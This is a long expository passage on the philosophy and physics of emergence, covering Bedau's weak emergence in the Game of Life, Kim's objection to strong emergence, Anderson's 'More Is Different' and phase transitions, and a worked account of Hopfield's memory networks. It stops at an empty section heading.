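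Interest in emergence revived from the 1960s, and by the 1990s scientists were using the word for things they had produced on computers, in systems whose rules they had written. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, proposed a definition to suit this usage. A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if one can derive it from the starting state, any outside influences and the rule governing the parts, "but only by simulation". Simulating a system here means applying the rule to all the parts, step by step, and seeing what happens.

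Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on an unlimited grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive a step earlier. A living cell survives if two or three of its neighbours were alive, and otherwise dies. In these pictures of a five-cell pattern called a glider, # marks a living cell:

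```
step 0     step 1     step 2     step 3     step 4
. # . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .    . . . .
. . # .    # . # .    . . # .    . # . .    . . # .
# # # .    . # # .    # . # .    . . # #    . . . #
. . . .    . # . .    . # # .    . # # .    . # # #
```

At the first step, the top cell dies because it has only one living neighbour, and a cell on the left of the second row comes alive because it has three. After four steps the original shape is back, one cell lower and one cell further right. The glider has moved, although each cell stays in place and only switches on or off.

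The glider's motion is not weakly emergent, although it looks like a perfect example of emergence. Working through four steps by hand is enough to prove that a glider on an otherwise empty grid moves n cells diagonally in 4n steps, so one division gives its position after four million steps. In *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, Bedau calls this kind of reasoning a short-cut derivation, and a property that has one is merely resultant.

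Predicting whether a glider will appear is usually much harder. Bedau asked whether a random scatter of living cells would, within a hundred steps, produce a glider that lasted at least twelve steps. In one of his runs a glider was forming by step 26, and in another none had appeared by step 115. The R pentomino, another five-cell pattern, produces debris and gliders for 1,103 steps before it settles down, and as far as Bedau knew, the only way to find this out was to run the pattern.

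Bedau had no proof that a short cut was impossible for the R pentomino. He relied on experience, since many people had studied such patterns without finding one. Conway proved that patterns in Life can carry out any computation, which implies that no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will ever settle down. But this does not rule out a short cut for the R pentomino in particular.

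Bedau's definition abandons a condition Broad thought essential, that not even the archangel could predict emergent behaviour. The archangel could predict the fate of the R pentomino, so Broad would have called it mechanistic. Bedau accepts this, but insists that the archangel would have to go through the steps as we do, only faster. In 2013 the philosopher Jessica Wilson objected that a definition built on derivability is about our knowledge and not about the world. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* answers this objection with a metaphysical interpretation of weak emergence. Bedau's own answer is that his definition depends on whether a short cut exists, even if nobody ever finds it. Weak emergence in his sense is therefore permanent, unlike Lewes's emergents, although we may change our minds about a particular case.

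Some weakly emergent patterns also have higher-level laws of their own, though the definition of weak emergence doesn't require them. Bedau compares two streams of six evenly spaced gliders. One comes by accident from a churning mass of cells, and only the histories of those cells explain it. The other comes from a glider gun, a pattern that emits gliders at regular intervals. Many arrangements of cells make a glider gun, so one can explain the second stream without knowing which of them produced it. Only the glider gun supports the claim that the whole has higher-level laws.

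### Strong emergence and Kim's objection

The philosopher David Chalmers kept the older idea under the name "strong emergence". In *Varieties of Emergence*, and again in a 2006 paper, he calls a high-level phenomenon strongly emergent when truths about it are "not deducible even in principle" from truths about the lower level. He links this notion to the British emergentists, which is right about Broad but not about Lewes. Chalmers thinks consciousness is the one clear case. He argues that a scientist who had never seen colours might know everything physical about the brain and still be unable to deduce what it is like to see red. Broad similarly argued that an archangel who knew the structure of ammonia could not predict its smell.

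Chalmers also uses the term "weak emergence", but more loosely than Bedau, for high-level truths that are unexpected given the lower-level principles. A surprising result with a two-line proof could be weakly emergent for him but not for Bedau. Chalmers considers strong emergence more radical because facts we cannot deduce from physics would suggest a need for new fundamental laws, as quoted in a blog post by brontosaurusrex (2020), *Two concepts of emergence*. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, makes a similar distinction between Weak emergence, which is compatible with the view that everything is physical, and Strong emergence, which is not.

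Many philosophers add that a strongly emergent property must have causal powers beyond those of the parts. Kim objected that such powers would be redundant. Suppose that a pain causes a wish for an aspirin. If mental states emerge from brain states, the wish occurs because some brain state underlies it, so the pain can produce the wish only by producing that brain state. But the pain also has an underlying brain state, which is enough to guarantee the pain. If the pain is enough to bring about the later brain state, then the earlier brain state is enough by itself, and the pain is superfluous as a cause. The pain is not an intermediate step between the two brain states either, because on this view it arises together with the earlier one, not as a later effect of it.

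Bedau replies that a weakly emergent cause does not compete with its parts because it consists of them. One of his glider guns fires a glider every 46 steps. A cell in the gliders' path comes alive when one touches it, stays alive for three more steps and is then dead for 42. The gun causes this rhythm, but it does so only through many cells following the rule. Likewise, when a wave knocks down a sandcastle, the wave and its water are not two separate causes.

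The reply works for weak emergence, and it would work for pain if pain were nothing more than brain activity. It doesn't help someone who believes in strongly emergent powers, which are by definition additional to the powers of the parts. They have to reject one of Kim's steps. Timothy O'Connor, for example, denies that an emergent property depends on a brain state that exists at the same moment. He thinks earlier conditions cause the property, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, so one emergent state could cause another directly.

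### What would count as evidence

A property is emergent in Hempel and Oppenheim's sense if it does not follow from a particular theory and description of the parts. A measurement that contradicts the theory's prediction, as with diamond, is enough to show this. Showing weak emergence requires a derivation by simulation and a reason to believe that no short cut exists. The reason can be a mathematical proof or, as in Bedau's examples, a long record of failed attempts to find one. Bedau meant his definition to cover neural networks, among other systems. Every output of a network on an ordinary computer follows from its parameters, its input and the rules of arithmetic, so the output can't be strongly emergent relative to them, however surprising it is.

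Failed derivations cannot establish strong emergence, since attempts to derive the chemical bond also failed until 1927. Even proof that a fact cannot be deduced may not be enough. *Emergence's Collapse Problem* reports Wilson's view that deduction also fails for some facts that nobody doubts are physically acceptable.

Could an experiment do better? Suppose that physicists found atoms in living cells moving in ways that no known law predicts, as Lloyd Morgan would have expected. They could describe the motion by

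a = f + s·g.

Here a is an atom's acceleration, f is the acceleration that the known laws predict, g is the unexplained extra, and s is 1 inside a living cell and 0 elsewhere. An emergentist would attribute g to the cell as a whole. A critic could say that every atom has always had a disposition to accelerate by this extra amount when inside a living cell. Both would use the same equation, so any measurement that fitted one account would fit the other.

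Stephen Pepper raised a version of this problem in 1926, and Sydney Shoemaker later argued that hidden dispositions of this kind are always available. Broad had already conceded that it makes no practical difference whether we describe chemistry by latent properties or by irreducible laws. O'Connor answers that when the behaviour of particles changes sharply with some feature of the whole, we should attribute a new property to the whole unless the rival theory is equally elegant. He may be right, but the experiment cannot settle which theory is better. Evidence against strong emergence is easier to get, because successfully deriving a property of the whole from the parts is enough to rule out strong emergence for that property.

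## Anderson's argument from physics: levels of complexity and broken symmetry

The British emergentists looked for properties that nobody could deduce from the parts. Anderson (1972), in *More Is Different*, argued for new properties while fully accepting reductionism, the view that one set of fundamental laws governs all the matter we know, including our minds and bodies. But he thought people who accept reductionism tend to also assume that anyone who has the laws could start from them and "reconstruct the universe". He called this the constructionist hypothesis and argued that it is false.

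The Game of Life shows that someone can know a system's laws without being able to work out everything they produce. Conway invented the game's rule but did not know whether any pattern could grow for ever, so he offered a $50 prize for the answer. A group at MIT won it in 1970 by finding such a pattern, the glider gun.

Anderson was arguing most directly against a ranking of the sciences. The physicist Victor Weisskopf had divided research into "intensive" work, which looks for fundamental laws, and "extensive" work, which explains phenomena by known laws. Anderson, who studied solids, had heard a leader in materials science quote this distinction at a meeting on fundamental problems in the field and urge the participants to accept that there were few or no such problems. If constructionism were true, that conclusion would be fair, since nearly everyone outside particle physics and parts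 of astrophysics would only be working out the consequences of known laws.

### What Anderson meant by a level

Anderson's own view was that "at each level of complexity entirely new properties appear", and that understanding them takes research as fundamental as any other. He arranged the sciences roughly in a line, using the rule that the elementary entities of science X obey the laws of science Y:

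| X | Y |
|---|---|
| solid-state or many-body physics | elementary particle physics |
| chemistry | many-body physics |
| molecular biology | chemistry |
| cell biology | molecular biology |
| … | … |
| psychology | physiology |
| social sciences | psychology |

Anderson denied that a science X, whose elementary entities obey the laws of a science Y, is "just applied Y". He argued that each level of complexity needs new laws and concepts, and that finding them takes as much inspiration as it did at the level below.

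A level in this table is the subject matter of a science. Making a thing bigger doesn't by itself move it up a level, since a tonne of iron belongs to the same science as a gram. This matters when later writers treat a language model's size as one of Anderson's levels. His argument partly allows that reading, because he attributed the failure of constructionism to both scale and complexity, and most of his evidence is about scale. That evidence comes almost entirely from physics and chemistry. For the lower rows of the table he relies on analogy, and he admits to piling speculation on speculation.

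### From ammonia to sugar

An ammonia molecule has one nitrogen and three hydrogen atoms, which chemists draw as a pyramid with the nitrogen at the top. The nitrogen is slightly negative and the hydrogens are slightly positive, so the pyramid should have an electric dipole moment, a separation of positive and negative charge along a definite direction. Anderson found this strange as a graduate student because a professor was teaching that nothing has a dipole moment.

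The professor's exact claim was about stationary states, which do not change with time. Such a state must be as symmetric as the laws that govern it, and the laws governing ammonia are the same for the pyramid and its mirror image. The pyramid is not a stationary state, because the nitrogen passes between the hydrogens to the other side by quantum tunnelling, in which a particle crosses an energy barrier that would stop it in classical physics. This turns the pyramid inside out about 3 × 10¹⁰ times a second. The stationary state is an equal combination of the pyramid and its mirror image, and it has no dipole moment.

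Anderson then moves on to heavier and larger molecules. Hydrogen phosphide, which has phosphorus in place of nitrogen, weighs twice as much as ammonia and, he writes, inverts at a tenth of the rate. Nobody had seen phosphorus trifluoride invert at a measurable rate, though in theory it should do so in a reasonable time. Sugar molecules, which have about 40 atoms, never invert, so a chemist can ignore inversion in them. All those that organisms make twist the same way.

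The rates differ so much because tunnelling depends exponentially on the barrier. For a flat barrier, the rate of inversion falls roughly as e^(−S), with

S = w√(2MB)/ħ,

where w is the width of the barrier, B is its height above the energy of the particle, M is the mass that has to move and ħ is a constant of quantum mechanics. Raising S from 10 to 20 makes the inversion about 22,000 times slower. A modest change in a molecule can therefore turn a process that happens billions of times a second into one that nobody will ever see, although the law is the same throughout and has no threshold in it.

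Anderson's figure for the inversion rate of hydrogen phosphide is probably much too high. The molecule's barrier to inversion is far higher than ammonia's, and spectroscopists had still not detected the inversion by 2016. A slower rate would still fit the trend he describes. A bigger weakness is that the series does not isolate the effect of having more parts. Ammonia, hydrogen phosphide and phosphorus trifluoride all have four atoms, and differ in mass and barrier height. Only sugar has more atoms, and Anderson points out that living things are responsible for its uniform handedness. Chemists who make sugar without living things get equal numbers of left-handed and right-handed molecules.

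The molecules do support the claim that people need some concepts they didn't derive from the laws, even when the laws are complete. Anderson challenges his readers to predict ammonia's inversion from quantum mechanics without using the pyramid, even though no stationary state of the molecule is a pyramid. Scerri describes a similar gap, since chemists usually put a molecule's structure into the calculation by hand.

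### Crystals and superconductors

Anderson defines symmetry as the existence of different viewpoints from which a system looks the same. The laws that govern atoms are the same at every point in space. In a crystal, however, the atoms sit at regularly spaced positions, so a point on an atom differs from a point between two atoms. The crystal is still symmetric, but less so than empty space. Physicists call it broken symmetry when a large system settles into a state with less symmetry than the laws that govern it.

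Like the ammonia pyramid, some crystals have a dipole moment, and in some of these an electric field can reverse it. The reversed state has exactly the same energy, and the laws of physics allow both states equally. But the crystal is so large that neither heat nor tunnelling would flip it, even over the age of the universe.

Broken symmetry also has consequences that one would not guess by looking at a few atoms. Pushing one end of a steel bar moves the other end, even though each atom exerts appreciable forces only on its near neighbours. The bar has less energy when its atoms keep fixed positions relative to one another, so it responds as a whole. Anderson thinks the rigidity of most solids arises this way, and he sees a deep analogy with superconductors, which carry electric current without resistance.

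Superconductivity is Anderson's best evidence against constructionism. Physicists had all the fundamental laws they needed to explain it for 30 years before John Bardeen, Leon Cooper and Robert Schrieffer did so in 1957. If anything, the delay understates the difficulty, because the theorists were explaining a phenomenon that experimenters had discovered in 1911, whereas a constructionist would have to predict it without having seen it.

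A derivation that takes a long time may still be possible, though, and physicists did eventually derive superconductivity. It stopped being an emergent by Lewes's definition once they could trace how it arises. By Broad's definition, it was never an emergent if his archangel could have derived it from the laws in 1927. Delays also vary greatly. Heitler and London explained the bond in the hydrogen molecule after about a year. Anderson's examples show that people who know the laws can be unable for a long time to construct what follows from them. This is a weaker claim than Broad's about emergence, and it is easier to establish.

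### Why a sharp transition needs infinitely many particles

Anderson had another reason for thinking that such behaviour is hard to construct. Physicists describe some atomic nuclei as football-shaped, although three, four or ten particles whirling about each other do not define such a shape. They work out how a large body of that shape would behave and recognise an imperfect version of the pattern in the nucleus. Anderson wrote that deriving this behaviour from the fundamental laws with a computer would require "two impossible things", first solving a problem with infinitely many bodies and then applying the result to a nucleus with a finite number.

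The same is true of phase transitions. Kadanoff (2009), in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*, explains why with the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Each site on a grid has a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1), and neighbouring spins have lower energy when they point the same way. The probability of any arrangement is proportional to e^(−H/T), where H is its energy and T is the temperature in units of energy. The sum of these terms over all arrangements is Z, and the free energy is F = −T ln Z. The magnetization and other bulk quantities follow from how F changes with temperature or magnetic field.

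Two spins have four arrangements, so for them

Z = e^(K+2h) + e^(K−2h) + 2e^(−K),

where K is the strength of the coupling between the spins divided by the temperature, and h is the strength of the outside field divided by the temperature. Every term is positive and varies smoothly with K and h. Their sum is therefore smooth too, and so is its logarithm. With N spins there are 2^N terms, but the argument doesn't change. A jump or a corner can appear only when the number of terms is infinite.

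Physicists took some time to accept this. At a 1937 meeting in memory of Johannes van der Waals, the audience could not agree on whether a sum like Z could describe a sharp transition, so the chairman, Hendrik Kramers, put the question to a vote. In *Theories of Matter* (2010), Kadanoff calls the requirement for some kind of infinity the "extended singularity theorem".

### A magnet in one equation

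Mean-field theory, which Pierre Curie and Pierre Weiss developed for magnets, gives the easiest account of a phase transition. Kadanoff starts with a single spin in a field h, whose average value is tanh h. This function rises smoothly from −1 to +1 as h goes from large negative to large positive values. In a magnet, each spin also responds to its neighbours. The theory replaces those neighbours, which keep flipping, with their average value m. If a spin has z neighbours, it behaves as though it were alone in a field of h + Kzm. With no outside field, and with Tc/T written for Kz, the average spin must satisfy

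m = tanh(m Tc/T).

Zero always solves this equation. When T is above Tc, it is the only solution, because tanh x is smaller than x for every positive x. Below Tc there are two more solutions, of equal size and opposite sign. One can find the positive solution by guessing a value for m and repeatedly substituting the result back into the equation. At half of Tc the equation is m = tanh 2m, and a first guess of 1 gives 0.964, then 0.959, then 0.958, after which it barely changes.

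| Temperature | m |
|---|---|
| above Tc | 0 |
| 0.99 Tc | ±0.17 |
| 0.9 Tc | ±0.53 |
| 0.5 Tc | ±0.96 |

Temperature is the control parameter here, the quantity an experimenter changes. The magnetization m is the order parameter, a quantity that is zero in one phase and non-zero in the other. As the magnet cools through Tc, m grows continuously from zero, but so steeply that it reaches 0.17 at one percent below Tc. If one instead keeps the magnet below Tc and changes an external field from slightly negative to slightly positive, m jumps from a negative value to a positive one without passing through the values in between. Whether a magnet changes continuously or with a jump thus depends on which control parameter one varies.

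The table also shows broken symmetry. The equation is symmetric between up and down, but a magnet at 0.9 Tc must have a magnetisation of +0.53 or −0.53, because the state at zero has a higher free energy than either. In practice, a small stray field usually determines which.

Describing a thousand spins, which have about 10³⁰¹ possible arrangements, by the single number m is coarse-graining. The equation is an effective theory because it predicts m from the temperature without using the state of any individual spin. Suppose each spin has four neighbours with a coupling of 3 units in one material, and six neighbours with a coupling of 2 units in another. Both materials have the same Tc, so the theory predicts the same magnetization for both at every temperature. Tc and T screen off the layout of the spins, which means that for someone who has measured Tc and T, learning the layout would add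 nothing to the prediction. Krakauer and colleagues look for theories of this kind in language models.

The magnetization of this model therefore obeys a higher-level law, but it is not weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because one can compute it in a few steps on a calculator without simulating the spins.

Simple effective theories can also be wrong. Mean-field theory ignores fluctuations, which become correlated over long distances near Tc. Just below Tc, the magnetization is proportional to (1 − T/Tc)^β. The theory gives β = 1/2, but Batterman (2004), in *Critical Phenomena and Breaking Drops*, puts the observed value much closer to 0.325. Doubling the distance below Tc should multiply the magnetization by about 1.41, but in real magnets it multiplies it by about 1.25. The theory also predicts that a single line of spins will become magnetized, although heat breaks up the alignment at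 any temperature above absolute zero. Kadanoff calls it a "grave failure" that the theory predicts a sharp transition even in some small systems.

Only experience shows which details we can ignore. When a drop of water breaks away from a tap, the neck of water takes on a characteristic shape just before it snaps. Batterman reports that the shape would be the same if the drop came from a wave breaking on a lake. But when the liquid in the drop is much less viscous than the liquid around it, the shape depends on how the drop formed, so we can't ignore that detail.

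### The dispute over infinite limits

The water in a kettle boils, but it contains a finite number of molecules, so according to the argument about Z it cannot undergo a perfectly sharp transition. Kadanoff accepts this and concludes that phase transitions are, in some sense, "products of the human imagination", formed by extrapolating from large bodies to infinite ones.

Batterman disagrees. He thinks the difference between liquid and vapour is a real physical discontinuity, and that a theory has to represent it by a mathematical one. Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the behaviour of particles, can do that only for infinitely many particles. He doesn't think it helps that a large finite system comes close, because "smooth curves are smooth no matter how sharp they appear". He concludes that one should give up trying to reduce thermodynamics to statistical mechanics at critical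 points, where continuous transitions occur.

Butterfield (2011), in *Less is Different*, argues that phase transitions are both emergent and reducible. He counts behaviour as emergent if it is novel and robust compared with some other class of systems, and he defines reduction as deduction aided by suitable definitions. One can deduce perfectly sharp behaviour from statistical mechanics by letting N, the number of particles, go to infinity. A weaker form appears when N is finite, and only that form is physically real.

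His answer to the point about smooth curves uses a simple function that stands for the magnetization below Tc as the external field x passes through zero. The function is −1 for x below −1/N and +1 for x above 1/N, and it rises in a straight line between those points. At x = 0.001 its value is 0.01 when N is 10, 0.1 when N is 100, and 1 when N is 1,000 or more. The curve has a jump only in the limit of infinite N, but its values approach that limit steadily as N grows. The change at infinity therefore seems mysterious if one looks only at whether the curve has a jump. With 10²³ particles, the rise is so narrow that the curve with the jump can be used without losing accuracy, and it is much easier to work with.

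In a 2010 passage that Butterfield quotes, Batterman admits to having spoken "rather sloppily" of genuine physical singularities, and says it is better to think of a genuine qualitative change at a given scale. His better argument comes from renormalization, which Kadanoff describes in *Relating Theories via Renormalization* (2011) as a method for connecting theories at different length scales. Kadanoff credits Kenneth Wilson with turning it into a theory of phase transitions in 1971. Anderson's essay does not use renormalization, as Mainwood's thesis *Is more different* (2006) observes, but Anderson's later work does.

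In one version of the method, a physicist groups the spins into blocks of two by two, replaces each block with a single spin, works out how strongly the new spins affect each other (their couplings), and repeats the process. At the critical temperature, the couplings approach values that further grouping leaves unchanged, called a fixed point. How the couplings change near the fixed point determines exponents such as β and explains why very different materials can share them. But a finite grid allows only a limited number of rounds, and one of 1,024 by 1,024 spins shrinks to a single spin after ten. Batterman (2017), in *Philosophical Implications of Kadanoff's Work on the Renormalization Group*, challenges anyone who calls the infinite limit a mere convenience to explain how to find a fixed point without it, and says he has not seen even a sketch of an answer.

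This is a good reason to think that physicists need the infinite system to explain the exponents. It does not show that a real magnet contains a discontinuity, nor does it refute Butterfield's case against physically real infinities. But his description of the limit as a matter of convenience and accuracy looks too weak. Lavis, Kühn and Frigg (2021), in *Becoming Large, Becoming Infinite*, use renormalization to argue that large finite systems have phase transitions in the form of "incipient singularities", so the method can also support positions other than Batterman's.

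Butterfield also endorses Mainwood's proposal, under which finite systems, such as the water in a kettle, can undergo phase transitions. A finite system undergoes one if the free energy of its infinite counterpart has a singularity. One can add that the finite system must be large enough, which excludes four spins in a square. This requirement is vague, but the everyday term "boil" is also vague.

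Some of the disagreement arises because claims of reduction and emergence compare different things. *Confusions over Reduction and Emergence* points out that the successful claim of reduction relates two theories of the same system, thermodynamics and statistical mechanics, while the successful claim of emergence relates systems with few components to systems with many. Both claims can be true, and neither uses "level" in the sense of Anderson's table of sciences.

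Anderson wrote that taking the limit is "not only convenient but essential", which sounds like Batterman's view. But Anderson's case against constructionism requires only that large systems behave in ways people would not expect from small ones, and Butterfield agrees that they do. The case doesn't depend on real infinities or sharp changes. McKenzie (2025) takes novelty to be the defining feature of emergence, and notes that nobody has established that discontinuities or singularities are necessary or sufficient for it.

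### Weinberg's defence of fundamental laws

The particle physicist Steven Weinberg defended reductionism in a 1995 essay in The New York Review of Books. He asked readers to imagine every scientific principle as a dot on a chart, with arrows running into it from the principles that explain it. Traced backwards, the arrows all seem to come from a common source, the final laws of nature. For Weinberg, a deeper level is one closer to that source. His levels are therefore positions along a chain of explanation, whereas Anderson's are sciences that need their own concepts.

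Weinberg calls this view grand reductionism and distinguishes it from "petty" reductionism, which explains things by what they are made of. He also distinguishes reductionism as a view of nature from reductionism as a research programme. A weather forecaster may do better to think about cold fronts than about molecules, but the behaviour of a cold front still follows from the properties of air and water vapour, which in turn depend on chemistry and physics. Weinberg accepts that life and mind emerge, but insists that the rules they obey are not independent truths.

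None of this contradicts Anderson's attack on constructionism, because Weinberg claims that the explanations exist, not that anyone could have found them by starting from the laws. The two men disagreed about what deserves to be called fundamental, and the answer mattered for research funding. Both testified in the US Senate about the Superconducting Super Collider, a very expensive particle accelerator that Congress later cancelled. Weinberg argued that the search for final laws has a special value that funders should take into account.

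Anderson (2002), reviewing Weinberg's *Facing Up*, agreed with 99 percent of Weinberg's opinions but replied that science is "more web than tree". Broken symmetry, irreversibility and evolution by adaptation appear in many sciences and don't necessarily depend on lower-level details. He therefore rejected Weinberg's claim that biology and economics have no free-standing principles.

The equation for the mean-field magnet follows from assumptions about spins, which is the kind of explanatory arrow Weinberg describes. But the same equation follows from many different arrangements of spins, so knowing the particular arrangement doesn't explain why the equation holds so widely. Weinberg could answer that a more general derivation from physics would explain that too, and renormalization partly provides one. Anderson is right that such principles don't depend on one particular set of details, but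 this doesn't show that they are free-standing in Weinberg's sense, meaning that they need no explanation from physics.

### The word "emergence"

*More Is Different* never uses the word "emergence" or "emergent". Later writers applied the term to Anderson's work. For example, the abstract of *Fifty years of 'More is different'* (2022) credits him with having "crystallized the idea of emergence". Anderson had accepted the term by 1991, when he looked back at the essay in *Is Complexity Physics?*, a *Physics Today* column, and called the new symmetry of a large system an "emergent property".

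He explains there that "emergent" is a philosophical term from nineteenth-century debates about evolution, and that it describes properties that do not already exist in a system or what underlies it. That is closer to Lloyd Morgan's use in the 1920s than to Lewes's in 1875, though Anderson's essay cites neither. Berti and colleagues are right that he wrote of entirely new properties at each level of complexity, but he was arguing about whether we can reconstruct the universe from fundamental laws, and did not offer the phrase as a definition of emergence.

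Anderson was also cautious about applying his physics to more complex systems. He suggested that crystals might be followed by structures that are regular but carry information, such as DNA or a line of type, and then by systems with regular pulses in time or parts with specialised functions. He wrote that at some point one has to stop talking about decreasing symmetry and start talking about increasing complication. He thought there might be "no useful parallel" between the way complexity appears in simple matter and in truly complex biological and cultural systems, except that in both cases it is far easier to take a system apart than to predict it from its parts. By 1991 he was enthusiastic about a general science of complexity, but he feared that it might end up like General Systems Theory, which he considered a premature attempt to cover everything.

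## Hopfield's simulated network: memory as a collective property

Anderson doubted that the way complexity appears in simple matter has a useful parallel in complex biological systems. Ten years later, Hopfield, also a physicist of solids, proposed such a parallel in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities* (1982). He observed that engineers who understand small circuits can plan large computers, but evolution has no plan. He asked whether some of the brain's abilities might arise spontaneously when many simple neurons interact. The atoms of a magnet form domains, regions where their magnetism points the same way, and moving fluids form vortices. Hopfield wanted to know whether similar collective effects among neurons correspond to useful computations.

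Unlike Anderson in 1972, Hopfield used the word "emergent", even in his title. He didn't define it, but he applied it to properties that many simple components produce collectively. *John Wettlaufer and Hans Hansson on the 2024 Nobel Prize* (2024) begins its commentary on Hopfield's award with Anderson's *More Is Different*. Hopfield did not cite that essay in 1982, and the only Anderson in his references is James Anderson, a psychologist.

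### Memory without addresses

An ordinary computer finds a stored item by its address, which is unrelated to its content. People often recall a whole item from part of it, and a content-addressable memory does the same. Hopfield's example is a reference to a 1941 physics paper by H. A. Kramers and G. H. Wannier. Such a memory might retrieve the full reference from "& Wannier, (1941)", and an ideal one would also cope with the misspelling "Vannier".

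Hopfield realised that some physical systems already behave like this. A ball rolling with friction over hilly ground comes to rest at the bottom of whichever hollow it started in. If the bottom of each hollow stands for a stored item, and the starting point for an incomplete or faulty version of it, the ball's roll to the bottom corresponds to recalling the item. A useful memory also requires a way to choose where the hollows are.

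Hopfield's units were either off (0) or on (1). The description below uses −1 and +1 instead, as later writers generally do, because this makes the arithmetic simpler.

1. The network has N units, and the state of unit i is sᵢ, which is +1 or −1.
2. The number Tᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection to unit i from unit j. No unit connects to itself.
3. To store a pattern ξ, which is a list of N plus and minus ones, one adds ξᵢξⱼ to every Tᵢⱼ. This raises the connection between two units that have the same value in the pattern and lowers it between two that differ. Further patterns go into the same connections by further additions.
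4. To recall, one sets the units to a starting state and updates them one at a time in random order. Unit i receives the input hᵢ, the sum of Tᵢⱼsⱼ over all the other units. It becomes +1 if hᵢ is positive and −1 if hᵢ is negative, and it stays as it is if hᵢ is zero.

Hopfield chose random updates because nothing in the brain seems to make all neurons act in step. The storage rule follows the psychologist Donald Hebb's 1949 proposal that connections strengthen between neurons that are active together, and Hopfield credited its mathematical form to earlier work by the physicist Leon Cooper and others.

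### A network of four units

Suppose we store the single pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) in four units. The rule gives these connections:

```
          unit 1   unit 2   unit 3   unit 4
unit 1       0        1       -1       -1
unit 2       1        0       -1       -1
unit 3      -1       -1        0        1
unit 4      -1       -1        1        0
```

If the network starts in the state (1, 1, −1, 1), which has an error in unit 4, the inputs to the four units are 1, 1, −1 and −3. Units 1, 2 and 3 already have the same sign as their inputs, so updating them changes nothing. Unit 4 has the value +1 and an input of −3, so it flips to −1 when it is updated. The network is then in the stored pattern, and no unit will change again.

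Hopfield assigned each state an energy,

E = −½ Σ Tᵢⱼ sᵢ sⱼ,

where the sum runs over all i and j, so that it counts each pair of units twice and the ½ corrects for this. This is the energy of an Ising magnet in which every spin interacts with every other. In the example, each of the six pairs contributes −1 if the two units stand in the same relation as in the stored pattern, and +1 if they don't. At the start, the three pairs without unit 4 contribute −3 and the three pairs with it contribute +3, so the energy is 0. After the flip, all six pairs contribute −1 and the energy is −6.

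The energy can never rise in any network whose connections are symmetric, meaning that Tᵢⱼ = Tⱼᵢ. The part of E that involves unit i is −sᵢhᵢ. If the unit changes by Δsᵢ while the others stay fixed, the energy changes by

ΔE = −Δsᵢ hᵢ.

A unit flips only to match the sign of its input, so when it flips, Δsᵢ and hᵢ have the same sign and ΔE is negative. Because every flip lowers the energy, the network can never return to a state it has left, and since it has only 2^N states, it must eventually stop changing.

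The proof requires both symmetric connections and updating the units one at a time. If unit 1 receives a connection of +1 from unit 2, while unit 2 receives −1 from unit 1, then unit 1 is stable only when their states are equal and unit 2 only when they are opposite, so the pair never settles. If both connections are +1 but the units update simultaneously, the state (1, −1) changes to (−1, 1) and back indefinitely.

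The proof guarantees that the network stops, but not that it stops at the right pattern. In the four-unit network, the stored pattern's mirror image, (−1, −1, 1, 1), also has an energy of −6, although nobody meant to store it. From the state (1, −1, −1, 1), which has two of the four units right, the network reaches the stored pattern if unit 2 or 4 updates first, and the mirror image if unit 1 or 3 does.

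### Simulations with 30 and 100 units

Hopfield's first simulations used a network with no stored memories. He gave 30 units random connections between −1 and 1 and did not require them to be symmetric, so the proof no longer applied. Thirty units have about a billion possible states, yet for a given set of connections, 50 runs from random starts all led to one of two or three outcomes. Usually the network settled into a stable state. Occasionally it alternated between states, or wandered irregularly among a few states close to one another. Runs with 100 units were slower and he measured them less closely, but they looked similar.

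This is Hopfield's clearest case of order that nobody put in, but it isn't yet a memory, because nobody chose the stable states. He then stored random patterns with the rule and started the network in each one to see whether it stayed there. With 100 units and 5 patterns, nearly all the patterns were stable. With 15 patterns, about half moved to a stable state with fewer than five wrong units, and the rest ended far from where they started. He concluded that a network of N units can hold about 0.15N memories before recall fails badly.

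The limit exists because the patterns share the same connections. When the network is in a stored pattern, that pattern gives every unit an input of the right sign, while the other patterns add random positive and negative amounts. In Hopfield's version of the model, the helpful input is N/2 and the typical size of the random input is √((n − 1)N/2), where n is the number of patterns. For 100 units and 10 patterns, these are 50 and about 21. The random input then outweighs the helpful input in about 0.9 percent of units, so a pattern has roughly a 40 percent chance of having no errors, compared with 60 percent in the simulation. The ratio of the two inputs depends almost entirely on n/N, so the limit grows in proportion to the number of units.

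Hopfield also stored 5 patterns in 30 units and started the network in random states. He counted each pattern's mirror image as a memory too, which made ten. About 85 percent of the runs ended in one of the ten, 10 percent in stable states with no obvious meaning, and 5 percent in stable states very close to a memory. Runs ended in some memories up to 20 times as often as in others.

When Hopfield instead started from a memory with up to 5 of its 30 units altered, the network reached the nearest memory more than 90 percent of the time. With 12 units altered, it did so only about 20 percent of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. Similar memories also interfered with each other. In a network of 100 units with eight memories, two that differed in 30 units usually both survived, but two that differed in only 10 often merged.

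### Damaged and simplified networks

Hopfield's units leave out nearly everything biologists know about neurons, so he wanted the network to have properties that would persist if the details of the model changed. He compared these properties to sound waves, which need collisions between molecules but would exist under any reasonable law for the force between the molecules.

- He "clipped" the connections, replacing each by +1 or −1 according to its sign. A clipped network of 100 units with 9 memories made about as many errors as an ordinary one with 12.
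- He made the connections one-way, so that if unit i received a connection from unit j, unit j received none from unit i. Recall had more errors, but the network still had stable states near the memories. By his calculation, the helpful part of the input falls by a factor of √2 relative to the random part.
- He limited each connection to whole numbers from −3 to 3. In an ordinary network, adding memories beyond the limit makes all of them irretrievable. With this restriction, new memories gradually displaced old ones, and the network could still recall the recent ones.

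The results with one-way connections matter most, because real neurons need not connect in both directions. They show that recall doesn't depend on the symmetry that makes the proof possible. They don't show that recall is fully independent of the network's details, since every network used the same storage rule or a simplified version of it. Some of the abilities Hopfield listed were also weak. When he added connections linking each memory to the next, the network could run through memories in sequence, but never more than four, and not faithfully.

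### The exact limit

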